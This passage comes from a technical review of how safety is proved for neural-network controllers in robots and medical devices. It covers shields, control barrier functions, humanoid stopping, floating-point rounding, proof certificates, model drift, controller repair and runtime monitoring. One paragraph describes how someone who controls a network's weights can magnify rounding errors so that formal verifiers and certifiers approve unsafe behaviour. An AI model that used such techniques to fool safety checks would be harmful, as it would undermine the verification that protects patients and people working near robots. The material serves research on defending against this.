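Using software that checks each step, an expert proves that the train can always stop in time if the shield relies only on this amount of braking. The shield is then safe for every θ and φ within the bounds. While the train runs, a statistical program uses noisy measurements of acceleration to tighten the bounds. Tighter bounds can only increase the guaranteed braking, so new information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

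The same idea would help the robot in the stopping example. If its makers knew only that the brakes provide a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, the filter would have to act at 2.36 metres. Once measurements showed at least 1.8, the filter could act at 1.43 metres, close to the 1.31 metres that the true value of 2 would allow.

The guarantee is probabilistic, because noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound. It also depends on the form of the equations. The train example treats θ and φ as constants, so a bound measured on new brakes could be wrong after they wear down. Feng and colleagues' method can handle some changing quantities, such as the slope of the track, if the expert can give a limit on how quickly they change. A measurement at one place then gives a bound for the track nearby, which loosens as the train moves away from that place.

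### CBF-RL: training a humanoid with a filter and then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function mainly to teach the policy to act safely. During training, a filter corrects the policy's unsafe actions, and the policy loses reward whenever it proposes one. They remove the filter before the robot goes into use. They argue that noisy estimates of a real robot's position make a filter difficult to use during operation.

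They prove a result about the filter for a point that can change its velocity instantly. If the filter corrects every step, then after k steps

h ≥ (1 − a)ᵏ × (starting h) − error,

where the error shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. With steps of any real length, h could still fall slightly below zero. The theorem covers neither a robot with legs nor a policy running without the filter.

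The evidence about removing the filter comes from experiments. The team tested policies for a simulated point robot in 1,000 random layouts of obstacles.

| Training method | Reached the goal with the filter | Reached the goal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained with no protection. Phan and colleagues found a similar effect in their pendulum experiment. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the filter raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could be chance. The filter helped more when the team added random disturbances, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. Training with the filter also avoided collisions during learning. Even so, the best policy without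 a filter failed in about 7% of layouts, which is far too often for a machine working near people.

The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation. For obstacles, h was the distance between the robot and the obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. For stairs, it was the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. Running without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps on which an ordinary policy stumbled. These demonstrations are encouraging, but the paper gives no success rate for the real robot, and its theorem does not apply to those runs.

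Other researchers keep the filter running on humanoids. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one system that filters a remote operator's commands to a G1 humanoid, using obstacle positions from a headset, and another that filters a learned policy's movements but assumes the layout of the surroundings is already known. The paper's own system uses a depth camera on the robot. These designs still need evidence that the whole robot follows the corrected command. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests whether a filter designed for a simplified model still prevents collisions when the full robot moves differently from the model.

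### Why a humanoid is harder to shield

The shields for robot arms rely on the arm being able to stop. A humanoid has to keep its balance, so if it receives a stop command in mid-step, it first has to put its foot down. Suppose it walks at 1 metre a second and needs 1.5 seconds and 0.9 metres to come to a stable stand. A person walking towards it could cover 2.4 metres in that time, so the shield would have to act while the person is still 3.3 metres away.

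In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a work cell for a G1 humanoid that was smaller than that, 3 metres by 1.5. When a light curtain detects someone entering, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command. In a similar Siemens design for ordinary machines, the detection and control stages together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours, and two switches then cut the power. In the humanoid cell, the balancing policy has to bring the robot to a stand instead. There is no accepted failure rate for that step, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the whole system meets a safety level.

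Building a shield for a humanoid would require knowing from which states the robot can still stop. The G1's 12 leg joints alone have 24 position and speed values, far too many for a grid calculation. The equations also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. A foot can push against the floor but can't pull on it, which limits how the robot can recover its balance.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) consider an exact calculation impractical, so in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* they estimate which states a robot can stop safely from. They recorded states from a real G1 humanoid, started the stopping controller from each one in simulation and noted whether the robot reached a stable stand without falling or colliding. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome, and it triggers a stop when the predicted chance of success gets too low. They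 concentrated their simulations on borderline states, because most ordinary ones are easy to stop from. This reduced the most dangerous error, predicting a safe stop when the robot would fall. The result is still an estimate for one known task and environment, and it depends on the simulator.

Companies already use walking policies trained in simulation. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy trained on thousands of simulated robots that had different physical properties and faced slips and pushes. The simulation produced years of experience in a few hours, and the policy then ran on ten real robots without further adjustment. Figure writes that such a policy "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots", but training does not guarantee even that, because it tries only a sample of the possible robots and situations. The ten real robots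 show that the policy can handle ordinary differences between machines, but Figure does not report how often they fell.

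## Whether the proof holds for the deployed system

Figure's engineers trained their walking policy on simulated robots and then had to trust it on real ones. A proof raises the same difficulty, because the verifier analyses a network that calculates with exact numbers and a patient or robot that obeys fixed equations. The proof may not hold when the network runs on a chip that rounds numbers, when the patient's kidneys are failing, or after the maker updates the software.

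### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model networks with exact real-number arithmetic, but deployed networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer should be 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 because adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a deployed network may give different outputs for the same input.

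Small rounding errors can make a proved property false. Some networks use the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 by about 0.000003 lowers the result by about 0.00000006. Similarly, a dosing network proved never to lower the dose as glucose rises could do so when deployed, though by too little to affect a patient.

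Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for larger failures in image classifiers. The certifier calculates how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. It certifies an image if, at that rate, no permitted change could erase the top score's lead. Murray and two colleagues had formally verified this certifier in earlier work. It uses exact arithmetic, and its conservative bounds might have left enough margin to cover the rounding.

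Murray found pairs of almost identical images that the network classified differently, although the certifier had ruled this out. For three normally trained networks, the images differed by at most about 0.000002, while the usual tests allow differences of 0.14 to 0.3. No approved test image failed at the usual sizes. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some specialised chips use, failures appeared at differences of up to 0.009.

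Rounding errors are more dangerous when someone has deliberately altered the weights. Murray showed that someone who controls the weights can make these errors about a million times larger while barely affecting the certificates. Altering one network lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those approvals were wrong at the usual size. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of the arithmetic, and misled every verifier they tested. A manufacturer that trains its own controller faces little risk from this, but one that buys a network from a supplier should not rely on a proof that ignores rounding.

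The most direct remedy is to add a safety margin. Murray calculates the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere in the permitted range, and requires the top score to lead by that much more. In 64-bit arithmetic, no certificates were lost. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of images that the network classified correctly and the certifier approved fell from 95.40% to 95.31% for handwritten digits, and from 35.95% to 27.52% for a harder set of colour photographs. For the vancomycin controller, the equivalent would be to prove a limit slightly below 20 mg/L, with a gap large enough to cover the calculated rounding error. Murray's theory does not yet cover the non-standard shortcuts that some chips use.

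Developers can also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Researchers have shown how to bound its rounding error. A third option is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but current tools are not ready for this. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network tasks with known answers. On average, the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

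Rounding even makes it harder to tell whether a counterexample is real. In earlier rounds of the VNN-COMP competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 could no longer overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on numerical details.

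### Verifying the wrong copy

Developers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn that the conversion can change what the network computes, and that ordinary mistakes in preparing the data can make a proof irrelevant. Suppose a verifier proves a property of a network for glucose inputs between 0 and 1, but an insulin pump's software gives the network readings in milligrams per decilitre. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the pump because those readings fall outside the range it covers.

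TorchLean avoids the conversion by defining the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and using that definition to both run and verify the network. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors. A manufacturer can catch many of these mistakes with less effort by feeding the same inputs to the verified file and the finished device and comparing the outputs.

### Proofs that a second program can check

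Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and in the 2025 competition two leading tools wrongly reported that none existed. Proving a verifier's own code correct is rarely practical, because verifiers are large programs optimised for speed. Instead, a verifier can record the steps of its proof in a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

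Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe certificates that follow the verifier's division of the problem into cases. The two-unit network from the section on surgical robots shows how this works. Its output is y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.6. The certificate covers every combination of on and off:

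- **Both units off:** y = 0.
- **Both units on:** y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 0.
- **Only the first on:** y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
- **Only the second on:** y = x₂ − x₁. Adding x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the list is complete and redoes the additions. For each case, the certificate only has to include a multiplier for each inequality, which is the number of times to add it (here, once). Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear conditions in a case contradict each other, so the checker never has to search for a proof.

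The main drawback of certificates is their size, since each extra unit in the network can double the number of cases. Verifiers also record many intermediate results that the final proof never uses. Isac and colleagues removed these, which made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some of a verifier's time-saving methods do not work with certificates, so users have to switch them off.

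The checker must be reliable too. The one built into Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it is open to rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural networks that researchers have proved correct, and notes that tools with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates. With a certificate and a proved checker, the vancomycin proof would no longer have to rely on Marabou's answer as an axiom, but that answer would still be about the network in exact arithmetic.

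### When the model is wrong or out of date

No certificate can show that the equations describe the patient or the robot. In the surgical studies that Shahid and colleagues reviewed, success rates were up to 50 percentage points lower on hardware than in simulation. The Glycemic Safety Tube's proved upper limit did not hold on a more detailed simulator.

A once-accurate model can also go out of date. Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from the records of American veterans' hospitals and tested them on nine later years of admissions (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models continued to rank patients well by risk, but they overestimated that risk, and the regression models' error grew over time.

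The change can also be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert from a widely used sepsis warning model each day rose from 9% to 21%, although nobody had changed the model. A table of transition probabilities from earlier sepsis patients could go out of date just as quickly, and any probability of harm calculated from it would then be wrong.

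Engineers can look for such errors with conformance testing. They give the real system and the model the same inputs, then check whether the model allows every measured state. If it excludes one, they widen the model's allowance for disturbances until the model allows that state, then repeat the proof.

The robot that halves its distance from a target shows how this affects a guarantee. Suppose its next position is 0.5x, with an error of at most w. It stays within a distance r of the target if 0.5r + w ≤ r, so r must be at least 2w. With an assumed error of 0.05 metres, the robot provably stays within 0.1 metres. If a test run shows an error of 0.08 metres, the guaranteed distance grows to 0.16 metres. If there were an obstacle 0.15 metres from the target, the robot would no longer have a safety proof, even if it had never hit anything.

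Passing the tests is still only statistical evidence. By the rule of three, if 300 independent runs produce no measurement outside the model's range, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs would produce one. Patients are also harder to test than robots, because an engineer can load a robot arm to its limit but a doctor cannot overdose a patient to check whether the equations still hold. Patient records therefore contain few of the extreme states that a safety proof is mainly about.

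### Repairing a controller without retraining all of it

A manufacturer that retrains its network needs a new proof, and a change control plan can set the criteria for passing in advance. If the new network fails, the manufacturer can train it again, but this may introduce a different fault. Repair methods instead change only the part of the controller that caused the failure. Manganaris and colleagues note that developers have mostly applied these methods to classifiers and other networks outside robotics. In a moving robot, the error may occur several steps before the collision.

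Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, deal with such delayed effects. Their controllers divide the possible states into a finite grid of cells and assign one action to each cell, so changing one cell leaves all the others alone. The repair program, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. It calculates the reachable states step by step until a possible failure appears.
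2. It looks for a different action that avoids the failure. If there is none, for example because a car is already too fast to brake, it goes back a step and tries again.
3. It chooses one action per cell that resolves all the failures found so far, staying close to the original controller.
4. It repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The team used ReachECO to repair five controllers for a car that follows another car. In one test, the team specified only that a collision was unsafe and allowed only full braking as a substitute action. The repair took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. When the team also specified the states in which a collision was already unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed about 8%. The repaired controllers are safe for unlimited time in the model, and their average reward rose from 2,434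 to 3,861. An existing method that trained controllers for another 200,000 steps produced none that was safe in every test.

On a second task, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but reachability analysis found a possible failure after three steps. Sampling may have missed a rare event, or the analysis may have flagged a failure that cannot occur because its reachable sets were too wide. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed the analysis. The team also certified three repaired controllers for spacecraft docking. No tool in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition fully verified the neural controller provided for that task.

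These systems have few state variables, and the method requires a controller built from cells. Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge. The guarantee also depends on the equations of motion, so a repair cannot correct an error in those equations.

If a robot's surroundings change, as when someone leaves a pallet in an aisle, the barrier function that certified its controller as safe does not cover the new obstacle. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and barrier function outside it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the barrier function's network. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both. They then check that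 the robot can cross the edge of the box safely in both directions.

They tested this on four small control problems, adding five obstacles one after another. The table gives the times for the first two.

| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
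| Pendulum | Failed within 2 hours | 932 s | 83 s |

Repair succeeded in every case, but full retraining failed on every problem once there was a second obstacle. Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this average covers only the three cases in which retraining worked, where repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the original ones.

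Repair also took less computing time than a shield, which has to intervene each time the robot meets the same obstacle. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total and the shield took 573. However, the robot has to detect the obstacle and locate it correctly before a repair can begin. It also needs a safe place to wait, for more than 15 minutes in the slowest case. The method checks the certificate on a grid of points, which would become unmanageably large for a robot with many joints.

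### Checking a certificate while the system runs

A full proof of a certificate covers every possible state, but a real system visits very few of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore checks the certificate during operation, and only for states the system could soon reach. At each step, a runtime monitor predicts those states from the current position and the limits on the controller's actions. If the certificate fails at any of them, the monitor triggers a safe response.

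The test case simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. Full verification took 50 seconds for the smallest certificate network and did not finish within two hours for a larger one. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

The number of warnings depends heavily on how far ahead the monitor looks. For one faulty certificate, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. An insulin monitor would have to look hours ahead because injected insulin acts for so long, and the range of possible states would be much wider by then.

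The monitor does not need access to the policy, so it could still work after retraining if the limits on the actions stayed the same. Its guarantee requires a correct model of the satellite's motion and requires every check to finish on time, but Henzinger and colleagues report average times. They acknowledge that a warning may come too late if the satellite is already close to leaving the safe region.

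### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of advanced AI provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee is quantitative and may be a limit on the probability of harm.

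Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson argues that models of complicated physical and biological systems are too incomplete to support strong guarantees, and that even with perfect equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

One reply is that a safety proof only needs limits that reality stays within, not a prediction of what will happen. The proof for Thumm and Althoff's robot arm assumes that no part of a person's body moves faster than 2 metres a second, and needs no theory of why people move. Similarly, one version of the vancomycin rule holds for any rates of absorption and elimination. But limits wide enough to be true may restrict the system too much for it to do its job. Allowing for every uncertainty more than halved the largest vancomycin dose,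 and even the exact rule gave the patient too little of the drug.

Expressing the guarantee as a probability is another way to allow for ignorance, but doubts about the model have to count too:

probability of harm ≤ probability of harm if the model is right + probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something decisive. The combined limit is then about 1%, and lowering it much requires better evidence about the model, not a stronger proof.

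Supporters can also point to monitoring, which lets the system switch to a safe fallback if its surroundings stop matching the model. This answers much of Dickson's objection for a robot arm, which can stop in a fraction of a second, but less of it for an insulin pump and even less for a walking humanoid.

Manganaris and colleagues take a middle position. They write that full certainty about future events is almost never achievable in unstructured surroundings, and they expect researchers to accept weaker guarantees in return for methods that work on realistic robots. They favour probabilistic guarantees over short periods, based on models that the robot updates as it works. Such a guarantee depends on how accurate the latest update is, but nobody has to describe the whole environment in advance.

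### Where AI-written proofs would help

AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs, including proofs of famous theorems. In a smaller example, Murray's work on rounding, AI tools helped develop the ideas and the Rocq proofs, while Murray directed the work and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorems.

AI should narrow the gaps that remain mainly because experts take so long to write proofs. It could extend the theory of rounding to more kinds of chip, prove certificate checkers correct and verify the software around a network. Murray's theory, for example, is machine-checked, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. AI could also make proofs about more realistic models practical. Singh and colleagues proved their glucose limits for a three-variable model, not the 13-variable simulator, and a proof for the larger model would include some of the delays that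 the smaller one leaves out.

Help with writing proofs would be less useful when the network is retrained. The proof about the patient can often stay the same. The slow part is the verifier's search through the new network, so faster search algorithms would help more.

AI can also write a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A proof assistant would accept a proof about a drug model with swapped absorption and elimination rates, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning, as Murray did. A developer would still need blood samples to measure how quickly the patients who will use the device eliminate the drug.
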